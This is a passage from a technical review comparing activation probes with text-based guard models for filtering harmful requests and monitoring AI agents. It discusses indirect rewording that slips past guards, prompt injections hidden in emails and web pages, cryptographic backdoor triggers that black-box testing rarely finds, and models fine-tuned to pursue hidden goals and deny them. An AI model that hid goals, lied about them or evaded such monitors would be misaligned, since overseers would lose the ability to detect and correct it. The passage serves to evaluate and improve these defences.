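Latent Guard's threshold was at +2.1, between the two groups at every level. The groups could differ because Gemma refuses the more serious requests, so the change within each request is better evidence. For the 344 requests that Gemma refused only when they were blunter, the harm reading was 3.8 standard deviations lower in the softer version. Across all 647 requests, the average drop from blunt to indirect was about 2.7. This fits the idea that Gemma answered because its harm reading had fallen. However, a second reading, which tracks refusal, also fell, and Karne didn't test whether either drop caused Gemma to answer.

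A lower reading for indirect wording is sometimes correct. Many people who ask about a crime for a story really are writing one, so in ordinary traffic the wording is evidence that a request is harmless. Every request in Karne's set was harmful by design, so any use of that evidence looks like an error there. A filter that ignored the wording would need another way to avoid blocking fiction writers.

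Text guards rely on wording too. Karne took a similar reading inside Qwen3Guard, and for the 344 requests it fell by 2.1 of that guard's own standard deviations. To test whether wording affects the verdict, Karne then changed the guard's activations while leaving the text alone. For half of the requests, Karne calculated the average change in activations from the indirect to the blunt version. With $e$ for the direction of that change and $s$ for its average size, the test replaced each activation vector $h$ at eight layers with

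$$h' = h + \alpha s e$$

so $\alpha = 1$ is one average step from indirect to blunt. Karne applied this to the indirect requests in the other half that Gemma had answered. The table shows the share that Qwen3Guard flagged.

| Size of step ($\alpha$) | Explicitness direction | Same, with the harm direction removed | Direction from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
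| 0.2 | 57% | 40% | 47% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 57% | 70% | 28% |
| 1 | 100% | 85% | 96% | 26% |

The fourth column is the most informative. Karne calculated that direction from indirect and blunt versions of harmless requests, so it shouldn't contain much about harm, yet a full step along it made the guard flag nearly every request. The guard's verdict on these requests therefore depends heavily on how blunt they appear. But Karne steered only harmful requests, so the test doesn't show whether the same step would make the guard flag harmless ones. Karne also cautions that the test covered only one guard and one kind of intervention, and that removing a single direction may leave other information about harm in place.

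Karne didn't steer any probes. For a linear probe at one layer, we can calculate the effect of adding the step there without an experiment, because the score $w \cdot a + b$ rises by $\alpha s (w \cdot e)$ for every request. That change in wording leaves the score unchanged only if $w$ is perpendicular to $e$.

If all filters made the same mistakes, combining them wouldn't help. Karne tested all 21 pairs of filters with a shared limit of 1% false positives. Flagging a request when either filter flagged it never beat using gpt-oss-safeguard alone. Averaging the two filters' scores beat it only once, for a pair of text guards.

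Karne concludes that the filters share a blind spot, but the results vary between pairs. Together, gpt-oss-safeguard and the attention probe missed 201 of the 344 requests, close to the 203 expected if their mistakes were independent. That pair did worse than the guard alone because each filter needed a stricter threshold to stay within the joint limit, and the probe's extra catches didn't make up for this. Averaging Qwen3Guard with the linear probe reduced the misses to 225, from 245 and 270 separately. So a probe could improve a weaker guard, much as Cunningham and colleagues found when they averaged a probe's score with a text classifier's.

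### Retraining a text guard

If text guards miss indirect requests because their training data lacked such requests, better data should help without access to the protected model. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on the other 197. Gemma answered 105 of those 197 when they were phrased indirectly. After each round of training, Karne reset the guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of ordinary prompts.

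| Training data | Recall, answered indirect requests | False alarms, indirect harmless requests | False alarms, harmless requests with alarming words | Average recall, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful requests in original wording, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
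| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Same, plus harmless requests with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

The guard in the third row was trained on indirect wording only in harmful requests, so it began to flag indirect wording even in harmless ones. Adding harmless requests at the same three levels removed most of those false alarms and kept most of the gain in recall. By comparison, loosening the original guard's threshold to allow 10% false positives raised its recall only to 68%.

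A common remedy for false alarms is to train on harmless requests that sound harmful. Karne added 1,350 of these from the OR-Bench collection, where many are phrased indirectly, to the training data in the second row, and recall on answered indirect requests fell from 42% to 4%. The guard seems to have learned that requests written this way are safe. When the training data included harmful requests at all three levels, recall on the indirect requests stayed high, but the gain on the 24 other test sets disappeared.

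The 89% is probably higher than the guard would score on real traffic, because the same language model rewrote the training and test requests, and the guard may have learned that model's style. The improvement on the other test sets was smaller, from 44% to 55%. Llama Guard 3 improved even more than Qwen3Guard on the indirect requests, from 5% to 90%, but it then flagged 30% of the harmless requests that contained alarming words.

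Still, the retrained Qwen3Guard caught far more of the answered requests than any of the probes had, without seeing Gemma's activations. The text was enough for a filter of that size to recognize these requests once it had been trained on suitable labelled examples. Karne didn't train the probes on the same examples, so they might have improved as well. Fine-tuning changed the guard's own activations, and the gap between its harm readings for refused and answered requests fell from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations. But a linear probe has less room to change, because training only adjusts how it weighs activations that the protected model has already computed.

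### Word counts as a baseline

A simpler objection to probes is that they may only be detecting keywords. Researchers test this by training a word-count classifier on the same examples. It represents each prompt by how often each word occurs, gives less weight to words that occur in most prompts, and learns a weighted sum that predicts harm. Its only information about a word's meaning comes from the labels of the training prompts that contain it. If this classifier scores as well as a probe, the test doesn't show that the probe detects anything more than vocabulary.

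Wang, Wei and colleagues reported such a result in *False Sense of Security*, released in 2025 and published at a conference in 2026. According to *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, their probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and how instructions were phrased. Simple word-count classifiers matched the probes, and both failed on new kinds of data. Equal scores alone wouldn't prove that the probes used the same cues, since two classifiers can be right for different reasons. Schwarz notes that the probes also failed when the researchers changed the text in controlled ways, and that they gave false alarms on difficult harmless requests. These failures make the keyword explanation more convincing.

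Schwarz made the same comparison on his 70 matched pairs of harmful and legitimate requests. His probes on five models had blocked between 48 and 69 of the 70 legitimate requests. He trained two text classifiers on the same 200 prompts as the probes, one that counts words and word pairs and one that counts short sequences of characters.

On the broad test data, the two text classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, close to the probes' 0.996 to 0.999. On the matched pairs, the text classifiers fell to 0.535 and 0.567, barely better than chance. The probes fell less, to between 0.701 and 0.860. A high score on the broad test is therefore weak evidence that a filter can tell harmful requests from legitimate ones on the same topic.

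The probes learned something from those 200 labels that still helped with the matched pairs, so they weren't just counting words. The text classifiers learned almost nothing useful. But the thresholds failed for both. The text classifiers blocked 66% and 80% of the legitimate requests and caught fewer of the harmful ones than the probes did.

Using other classifiers on the same activations didn't solve the problem. Schwarz tried logistic regression, a small neural network and a support vector machine, which can learn curved boundaries. These classifiers blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

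Better labels helped much more. Schwarz trained new classifiers on some of the matched pairs and tested them on the rest. The classifiers that used activations had an AUROC between 0.980 and 0.995, and the average of their two error rates was 4% to 11%. The word-count classifier reached 0.955 with an average error of 12%. Both the activations and the words therefore contained the distinction that the original probes had missed.

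Schwarz also tested whether adding activations improves predictions that already use the text. On the 70 pairs, it made the results slightly worse for all three models, by amounts too small to distinguish from zero. A test on so few pairs could miss a modest benefit. The results may also overstate how well word counts work, because a language model drafted the requests and, as Schwarz warns, his selection may have left patterns in the wording that a text classifier can learn.

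His results suggest that activations help most when a filter has few labels from the setting where it will be used. An operator can narrow the gap by collecting more suitable labels, whichever kind of filter it uses. Schwarz trained probes on a separate, more varied collection of about 3,000 labelled requests, without using any of the pairs. These probes blocked between 9 and 18 of the 70 legitimate requests and caught 87% to 97% of the harmful ones.

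### When the deciding fact is in neither

More labels can't help if neither the text nor the activations contain the fact that decides whether a request is harmful. In Schwarz's example, an incident-response team is analyzing malware with permission, and a criminal wants to adapt the same malware for an attack. If both send the same words with the same system prompt, any filter that reads only the text or the activations has to treat them the same way.

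If a share $p$ of the people who send those words are authorized, the filter's error rate on that text is at least

$$\min(p,\, 1 - p)$$

If 100 people send the same request and 90 of them are authorized, a filter that blocks it is wrong 90 times and one that allows it is wrong 10 times. Neither a better probe nor a larger text guard can reduce those 10 errors.

Users often claim authority, as in "I work in incident response". A text guard can read that claim too. A large model may be better at judging whether the claim fits the rest of the conversation, but it can't verify that the person has the job. Schwarz points to a similar limit in early intrusion detection, where monitoring the behavior of privileged programs could miss someone misusing credentials.

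His matched pairs don't test this case. He labelled each request by what it openly asked for, so the text shows the difference between the two requests in a pair. For authorization, he suggests that operators use evidence they can verify, such as a user's authenticated role or proof that the user owns the system.

### Tests on which probes do better

The best evidence against the keyword explanation comes from XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests use the same alarming words as harmful ones, such as a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* describes probes on four base models, which developers have not yet trained to act as chatbots. The researcher divided XSTest into eight groups by type of prompt, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so a classifier could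 not memorize how the alarming words in the test group were labelled.

The probes had average AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text classifier, which counted sequences of characters, reached 0.728. Each probe beat it in all eight groups. The probes and the text classifier used the same training prompts and the same kind of classifier, so the difference comes from the input.

The researcher then trained the probes and the text classifier on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench. The probes scored 0.669 to 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. For the Llama model, the margin was only 0.03 and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. The probes still detected something that the text classifier couldn't, but much of their advantage was specific to XSTest.

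It is also unclear how much of this advantage requires access to the protected model. A word-count classifier can't identify "Python" as a programming language if the word never appeared in its training data. A language model learns this from its general training, and so does the language model inside a text guard. The comparison shows that a probe on a language model can do better than word counts, but a text guard trained on the same prompts might do as well as the probe.

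The study mainly tested whether a probe still works after the developer changes the model. The researcher applied each base model's probe, unchanged, to a chat version and to a distilled version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the distilled models, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30° to 35°. If each class of prompts formed a round cloud and the rotation were the only change, the old probe would keep a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between the classes, or 87% at 30°. It kept 88% to 98%, which suggests part of the rotation was in directions the probe ignores.

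The AUROC on XSTest changed by −0.011 to +0.010 for the distilled models and by −0.006 to +0.027 for the chat models. An operator can therefore reuse the old probe instead of fitting a new one for each version, which makes probes easier to maintain, though a text guard needs no refitting either. The result suggests that the probes detect more than a plan to refuse, since they worked on models that hadn't yet had the developer's chat training. But the study didn't measure which requests the models answered, so it doesn't contradict Karne's finding.

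### A baseline for prompt injection

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Probes detect these injections with AUROCs of 0.97 or more on the usual test. But a classifier that used only seven numbers, such as the step in the conversation and the length of the text, reached 0.91 to 0.98. The usual test compares the moment when an agent reads an injection with other moments in the same conversations, so a classifier can pick out the injection from the timing and the extra text.

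The researchers then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. At their default threshold, the standard probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless moments in applications they had been trained on. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted to look like an injection. Adding examples like these to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%. As with Karne's guard, the improvement came from labelled examples in which only the harmful part differed.

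A word-count classifier trained on the same improved data distinguished attacks from the matching harmless moments about as well as the probe, or better. Its input was only the latest text the agent had read, without the user's request. This should be a serious handicap, because the researchers define an injection as text that asks for something other than what the user requested, but the benchmark's attacks were apparently recognizable from their wording alone. In applications seen during training, the probe and the word-count classifier may also have benefited from the attackers' account details, which the benchmark reuses.

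The probe had an advantage when the researchers tested on new applications with a threshold from the old ones. It flagged 82% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the text classifier flagged 38%. When the researchers instead set the threshold on ordinary traffic from the new application, the text classifier flagged 87% and the probe 74%. Setting that threshold requires no examples of attacks, so an operator who can collect ordinary traffic beforehand may not need the probe. The probe also caught more of the injections stripped of their usual formatting.

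### Activations inside the text guard

A probe can also read a text guard's activations instead of the protected model's. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, did this to adapt existing guards to an operator's own policy. Their probes estimate whether the guard's verdict is wrong under that policy, and the system reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. They use separate probes for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts because the only possible error is missing harm in the first case and blocking something harmless in the second.

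Across three guards and two datasets, the system caught between 29% and 81% of the harmful items that the guards had missed. Some of this came from flagging more items overall. With the guard Beaver on one dataset, the share of harmless items blocked rose from 2% to 9%. But with Llama Guard 3 on the other dataset, the system caught 35% of the missed items while blocking fewer harmless ones than before.

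The researchers also trained a word-count version on the same labels, with separate classifiers for the two verdicts. It caught between 3% and 59% of the missed items, fewer than the version that read activations in all twelve comparisons. A version that read only the guard's confidence score also caught fewer every time. So the guards' activations contained information about harm that neither their verdicts nor simple word counts captured.

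Reading activations clearly helps here, but the whole system is still a black-box filter, because the guard receives only the protected model's input and output. If anything, the result supports the sceptics, because it shows that a text guard can detect more harm than its original verdicts suggest once it has labels for the policy it is meant to enforce. Those labels came from another language model, GPT-5-Nano, applying a written policy, but the corrected verdicts' agreement with human labels also generally moved closer to GPT-5-Nano's own.

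### Which comparisons matched data and cost

The table shows which studies gave both filters the same labelled examples and a similar amount of computation, counting only what each filter adds.

| Study | Text filter in the comparison | Same labelled data? | Similar added cost? | Which did better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne | Ready-made guards, the largest with 120 billion parameters | No | No | Two guards clearly beat the probes, and one did clearly worse |
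| Schwarz, few and unrelated labels | Word and character counts | Yes | Yes | Probes |
| Schwarz, matched labels | Word and character counts | Yes | Yes | Little or no measurable difference |
| *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* | Word and character counts | Yes | Yes | Probes, by less on OR-Bench |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Word counts | Yes | Yes | Depends on the threshold |
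| Sandoval and Topcu | Word counts | Yes | Yes | Probes, but on the guard's activations |

Karne's comparison uses strong text guards, but these were trained on different data from the probes and take far more compute to run. The comparison helps an operator choose among existing filters, but it can't separate the effect of reading activations from the effect of the training data. The other studies match the training data and compute, but they mostly compare probes with classifiers that had no language training beyond the examples in that data.

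Schwarz comes closest to filling this gap. Besides counting words, he used the same matched pairs to train a classifier on the output of MiniLM, a small language model that turns a text into a vector. The classifier's AUROC was 0.908, lower than that of both the word counts and the activation classifiers. General language training was therefore not enough for a small model to match the large models' activations on this task. A text guard fine-tuned on the same pairs would be a stronger test, since fine-tuning lets the guard change what it computes, as it did in Karne's experiment.

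## How to test whether the internals contain what the filter needs

A probe can fail even if the activations contain what a filter needs, and it can succeed by using cues that are just as visible in the text. Before relying on a white-box filter, an operator therefore needs a better test of whether the model's activations contain enough information.

### A hidden switch that tests rarely trigger

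Black-box tests can miss behavior that appears only after deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model with a hidden internal variable $z(x)$, which is 1 for "trigger" inputs and 0 for all others. The model acts exactly like a safe one unless $z(x) = 1$. Triggers make up a share $\varepsilon$ of test inputs but a larger share $\delta$ of deployment inputs. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car that its developers rarely test in snow but a customer drives only in snow.

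Let $L$ be the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs. An evaluator draws $m$ test inputs at random, sees only the outputs and estimates the average loss in deployment. Whatever method the evaluator uses, its expected error on either the safe model or the unsafe one is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

The last factor is the probability that a sample of $m$ test inputs contains no trigger. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, the bound falls from 0.113 after 100 tests to 0.006 after 3,000. Black-box testing therefore almost always misses triggers much rarer than one in $m$, and increasing $m$ helps only if the evaluator has the resources to run more tests.

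If evaluators can choose their queries, Srivastava's bound shrinks to $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, at most 0.00025 in the same example. He uses cryptography to get a large gap between testing and deployment against these evaluators. The model stores an index $s$ that defines a function $f_s$, and an input $(x, \pi)$ is a trigger when $f_s(\pi) = x$. Someone with a secret trapdoor can make triggers, but an efficient evaluator who sees only outputs almost never finds one. Srivastava notes that an evaluator who could compute $f_s$ would choose any $\pi$, calculate $x$ and test the model on the pair. Anyone able to read $s$ from the weights could do this without training a probe.

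### What the white-box bound takes for granted

Srivastava's white-box evaluator uses a probe to guess $z(x)$ from the model's internals. The probe correctly classifies a share $\alpha_1$ of triggers and a share $\alpha_0$ of other inputs. Its quality is $\gamma = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 - 1$, which equals its recall on triggers minus its false positive rate. A perfect probe has $\gamma = 1$, and one that flags triggers and other inputs equally often has $\gamma = 0$.

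An evaluator who knows the probe's error rates can correct for them. If $p$ is the true share of triggers in deployment and $q$ the share of inputs that the probe flags, then $q = \gamma p + (1 - \alpha_0)$. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both triggers and non-triggers, so $\gamma = 0.8$, and it flags 26% of deployment inputs. The true share of triggers is then (0.26 − 0.10)/0.8, or 20%.

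The theorem states how many samples are enough to estimate the deployment risk to within $\varepsilon_R$, with a probability of failure of at most $\eta$:

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 \varepsilon_R^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

The evaluator needs this many inputs from deployment and the same number from testing. With $\varepsilon_R = \eta = 0.05$, that is about 61,700 inputs from each for $\gamma = 0.8$ and about 987,000 from each for $\gamma = 0.2$. For $\gamma = 0$, no finite number is enough.

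The theorem assumes that a working probe exists and that the evaluator knows its error rates. It therefore can't show that a model's internals contain a readable signal, which is the point in dispute. To measure $\gamma$, the evaluator would also need known triggers, and testing failed to find them.

The comparison with black-box testing is uneven too, because the white-box evaluator gets deployment data that the passive black-box evaluator lacks. With that data, a black-box evaluator could score the model's responses and average the losses. By a standard inequality that Srivastava also uses, this needs at most $\ln(2/\eta)/(2\varepsilon_R^2)$ samples, or 738 at the same settings. The advantage in the theorem therefore comes from the data, although a probe might still save effort where scoring responses takes a lot of work.

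The proof also contains an error. Srivastava's formulas for the average loss on each kind of input leave out how common each kind is. For the same 90% probe, suppose triggers make up 20% of deployment inputs and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true risk is 0.20, but the formulas converge to about 0.11 even with unlimited deployment data, which misses by more than the 0.05 tolerance. If we restore the missing factor, the probe's error rates cancel and the estimate becomes the plain average of the losses.

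All of this concerns evaluation, which estimates an average, while a filter judges one item at a time. The lower bounds don't apply to a black-box filter in deployment, because it sees the triggering input and the model's response. A filter also can't correct for its errors in aggregate, as an evaluation can. The 90% probe gives a good estimate of how common triggers are, but as a filter it would block one harmless request in ten.

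Random sampling can leave rare kinds of harmful request out of a filter's test set. If one kind makes up 0.1% of the requests being sampled, a random sample needs about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of including even one example. A filter can therefore score well on a large benchmark and still miss that kind completely.

### Comparing the best possible rules

Li and Shen address the question that Srivastava's theorem skips. When a representation takes only a few values, they can compute its information gap (the excess loss under the best rule) exactly. They list the situations, record the loss of every available action in each, and group the situations that look identical to the controller into cells. Within a cell the controller has to treat every situation alike, so its best choice is the action with the lowest average loss:

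$$\text{information gap} = \sum_{c} P(c)\,\min_{a} \mathbb{E}[\text{loss}(a) \mid c] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{a} \text{loss}(a)\right]$$

The two requests that looked identical to their controller show how this works. The losses come from human ratings.

| Action | Legitimate request | Fabricated documents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | 0.350 | 0.500 | 0.425 |
| Refuse | 0.525 | 0.100 | 0.3125 |
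| Help | 0.000 | 0.800 | 0.400 |

A controller that could tell the requests apart would help with the first and refuse the second, for an average loss of 0.05. A controller that can't tell them apart has to refuse both, for a loss of 0.3125, so the gap is 0.2625. If a filter can only accept or block, both kinds of error count equally, and the full situation determines the label, then the gap is the share of items that have the minority label in their cell.

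Li and Shen applied the audit to 96 situations from policy areas they had held out, using the small model SmolLM2 and two human raters. When the controller had only two on/off features, the gap was 0.148 for one autoencoder and 0.133 for another. Also giving it the text of the governing policy reduced the gaps to 0.117 and 0.108, so the missing text explains only a small part of the loss. In another sample of 80 situations, some from areas they had used to choose the features, the gaps were about 0.035. Testing in familiar areas may therefore make a representation look more sufficient than it is elsewhere.

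A positive gap proves that, on the recorded situations and scores, no rule using that representation can do as well as one with full information, so the designer has to change what the filter reads. But the gap doesn't show where the information was lost. The model's activations may never have represented the distinction clearly, or the distinction may have disappeared when the researchers ran the autoencoder, chose two features and reduced each to on or off. Many of the gaps vanished when more features were used. The result also depends on the scores, and the automatic losses had a rank correlation of only 0.38 with the human ones.

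A zero gap proves much less. Raw activations almost never repeat, so nearly every item has its own cell. A lookup table would then make no errors on the recorded items but would be useless for a new request. The exact audit therefore works for a filter that reads a few discrete features, but not for a probe that reads thousands of continuous numbers.

Checking pairs of items can also miss a conflict. Suppose a filter can ask, refuse or help, and each of three requests rules out a different action. Any two requests share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable for all three. Li and Shen prove that the smallest conflicts never involve more items than there are actions, so checking pairs is enough for a filter that only accepts or blocks. They built an artificial example of a three-way conflict, but their one candidate in natural language failed to replicate.

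### Overlap in a robot's safety filter

One way to audit continuous representations is to group vectors that are similar instead of identical. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) does this for robot control. The robot uses a world model, a network that turns camera images and motion readings into a vector and predicts how the vector will change. A safety filter takes such a vector and the planned action as input, and either allows the action or brakes.

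The researchers divide vectors and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe examples whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If one cell contains 600 safe examples and another contains 400 safe examples and one unsafe one, the overlap is 40%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must reject those 400 safe examples to reject the unsafe one, so it has to refuse at least 40% of the safe examples if it accepts no unsafe example in the data.

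In their experiment, a planner steers a simulated ball through a maze. A block somewhere in the maze is visible only to the camera. The researchers compared three representations: the planner's own vectors, those of a version also trained on safety labels, and those of a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They trained the same small classifier on each and set its threshold at the 11th lowest score among 598 held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter would accept a new unsafe action at most 2% of the time.

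| Representation | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block causes the danger | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's, with safety labels in training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The separate encoder had the least overlap and refused about half as many safe actions. With its filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did without one, and the share of runs with wall collisions fell from 37% to 6%. A trained classifier can refuse a smaller share of safe actions than the overlap, because it can make different decisions about vectors in the same group. On the planner's own vectors, the classifier refused 30% of safe actions, while the overlap was 96%. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the space. For the separate encoder,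 it was over 50% with half as many groups of vectors and 37% with twice as many. The overlap is useful for comparing representations divided equally finely, but it doesn't predict how many requests a filter will refuse.

A second test shows why the planner's vectors did badly. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so the same action was safe in one and unsafe in the other. The filter that used the planner's own vectors distinguished none of the pairs, while the one that used the separate encoder distinguished 86%. The planner's vectors for the two scenes in a pair did differ, but typically by only about a hundred-thousandth of the distance between vectors for unrelated scenes. They may still have contained information about the block's position, but the classifier couldn't use it.

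The same filter accepted almost exactly 2% of all unsafe actions, which was its limit, but it accepted 15% of those where the block was the danger. A filter can therefore have an acceptable overall error rate and still fail on the one kind of danger that its representation doesn't capture.

The separate encoder resembles a text guard, since it reads the original input and learns from safety labels, and the planner's vectors resemble the protected model's activations. By that analogy, the result supports sceptics of white-box filters. But a world model can learn to predict its own next vector without keeping track of the block, whereas a language model usually has to process the details of a request to answer it well. The study also covers only one maze and one world model.

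### What internals add when the label depends on the model

The most direct test is to give a monitor access to the model's internals and measure how much it improves. Parrack and colleagues (2025) proposed this for deception probes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes their "black-to-white boost" as how much better a monitor performs with probe scores than the same monitor does without them. This separates what the internals add from how good the monitor already was. The 2026 paper also concludes that access to internals helps less than researchers had hoped when the transcript is already enough to determine the answer.

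In later work on lie detection, *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts labelled by whether the model states something it has reason to believe false. They tested the probes on AI agents with a secret side task, and compared them with text monitors that could see everything the agents did except their reasoning. The best probe did slightly better than the best text monitor in both test environments, with an AUROC of 0.987 against 0.977 in one and 0.980 against 0.976 in the other.

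The difference was larger at a 1% false positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe beat a monitor based on Kimi K3 by 25 to 28 percentage points in the share of the agent's steps it flagged after the side task began. But this comparison has the same weakness as several earlier ones, because the probes had learned from labelled transcripts while the text monitors had only a prompt. The researchers also didn't combine probes with monitors, so they didn't measure how much adding a probe improves a monitor.

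They then chose a case that the text can't settle. Two fine-tuned models each deny having a particular hidden goal, but the denial is true for only one of them. A monitor that sees only the denial can do no better than guess. A probe on the models' activations separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995. Here the internals add information in Shannon's sense, because the label depends on the model's weights as well as on the text.

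An operator with access to token probabilities can sometimes do about as well as a probe without reading any activations. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each of eight models with hidden goals whether it had responded truthfully, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The median AUROC across the models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the probe.

The probe's results also depend on what the model represents at that moment. One model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it talks to free users, so by their definition it wouldn't be lying. An auditor who tested the model only as a free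 user would still have missed the goal.

A few months earlier, probes had performed much worse on similar models. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to have hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations. The models discuss these behaviors in their written reasoning but deny them in their answers. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Two probes and a classifier based on token probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 when a prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained models. A judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed.

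Seven of the eight models in the later study came from the earlier one. Hollinsworth and colleagues used more varied training data and, for their best results, probes that read many layers and tokens. The two studies also used different test cases, so the cause of the improvement isn't certain. But the earlier failure didn't prove that the activations lacked the information.

A successful test can also be misleading. Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 experiment in which a deception probe had caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. They found a mistake in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%.

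In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four language models, varying the detectors' access to the model, their training data (100 to 3,000 examples per model) and their size (1,200 to 30,000 parameters). The detectors started with only the reply text. The researchers then added word probabilities, followed by hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. Of the hidden layers, only the first one added made a crucial difference, while more data and larger detectors helped modestly. On kinds of lies absent from the training data, access to more layers didn't always help, but larger detectors still did.

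This design can show whether one resource can replace another. If a text filter trained on 3,000 labels does as well as a probe trained on 300, an operator can choose whichever is cheaper. Goyal and colleagues point out that the best score at any level of access is only a lower limit, since another detector might do better with the same access.

### A test protocol for a filter

Someone building a filter could combine these methods as follows.

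1. Fix the harm label, the point at which the filter acts and the false positive rate it may have. Then have reviewers label a sample twice, first from the text alone and then with everything the operator knows about the user and the service. Where the extra facts change the verdict, add those facts to the filter's input before considering activations.

2. Collect matched harmful and harmless items with the same topic and style, and hold out whole topics and attack types for the final test. Deliberately include rare kinds of harm, since random sampling may miss them. Mark the harmful requests that the protected model answers, because Karne's probes were weakest on those.

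3. Train several filters on the same examples. One should count words, one should be a fine-tuned text guard, and others should add token probabilities and then activations. Record the computation each adds, and train each with several numbers of labels. If the activation filter leads with 100 labels but not with 3,000, the internals mainly save labelling.

4. Train one more filter that combines the text guard's score with the probe's score, and compare it with the text guard alone. As controls, replace the probe's score with a second text classifier's score, and then with probe scores shuffled among the items. The first control shows whether any second opinion would have helped as much. The second should give no gain, and if it does, the test has a mistake.

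5. Set each threshold on fresh harmless traffic and compare recall on the held-out items, separately for each kind of harm. Only the items on which two filters disagree can show which is better. If they disagree on 12 of 400 harmful items and the combined filter is right about 10 of them, two equally good filters would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Report false alarms on matched harmless items as well, since a threshold set on ordinary traffic may not hold for them.

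6. If activations add nothing, look for the reason. For a filter that reads a few discrete features, compute the information gap exactly. For a probe on raw activations, give it more labels, then more layers and tokens, then a more flexible form. If held-out recall rises, the first probe was the problem. If none of these changes helps and the text guard still does better, the operator has good grounds to use the text guard, though not proof that the activations lack the information.

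## Where the filter's labels come from

A model's activations may separate harmful requests from harmless ones, but they also separate French from English and questions about zoos from questions about banks. Nothing in the activations identifies which of these separations is about harm, so whoever builds the filter has to define harm, usually with labels.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) fitted a linear readout of ten types of harm to activations at the last token of 10,583 labelled harmful prompts. The readout's average AUROC on new prompts was 0.937. With shuffled labels it was 0.497, which is no better than guessing. Because all the prompts were harmful, the score measures how well the readout distinguishes one type of harm from another, not how well it would find harmful prompts in ordinary traffic.

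An algorithm can also group activations without labels. *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation* (2013) studies how well this works when the data form two round clouds. Real requests divide by language, topic and length as well as by harm, so a filter still needs labels to find the division between harmful and harmless requests. If harm were the only division, one label would be enough to identify both groups.

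### How many labels a linear probe needs

The simplest probe, which Schwarz used, points from the average activation of the harmless examples to that of the harmful ones. Suppose each class forms a round cloud in $d$ dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the centres of the clouds are a distance $\Delta$ apart. With $n_1$ harmful and $n_0$ harmless examples, each of the $d$ numbers in the estimated direction has an error with variance $1/n_1 + 1/n_0$. Together these errors turn the probe away from the true direction, and the separation that remains along it is about

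$$\Delta_{\text{probe}} = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{d}{\Delta^2}\left(\dfrac{1}{n_1} + \dfrac{1}{n_0}\right)}}$$

If both classes have the same number of examples, the probe keeps half of the squared separation once the total number of examples reaches $4d/\Delta^2$. The number of labels needed therefore doubles when the dimension doubles, and falls to a quarter when the distance between the classes doubles.

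With 4,096 dimensions and $\Delta = 4$, the best possible probe would have an AUROC of 0.998. A probe trained on ten examples of each class reaches about 0.65, one trained on a hundred reaches 0.87, and one trained on 512 reaches 0.98. Real probes often do better with few labels, probably because activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. With only 50 dimensions, ten examples of each class would give 0.99.

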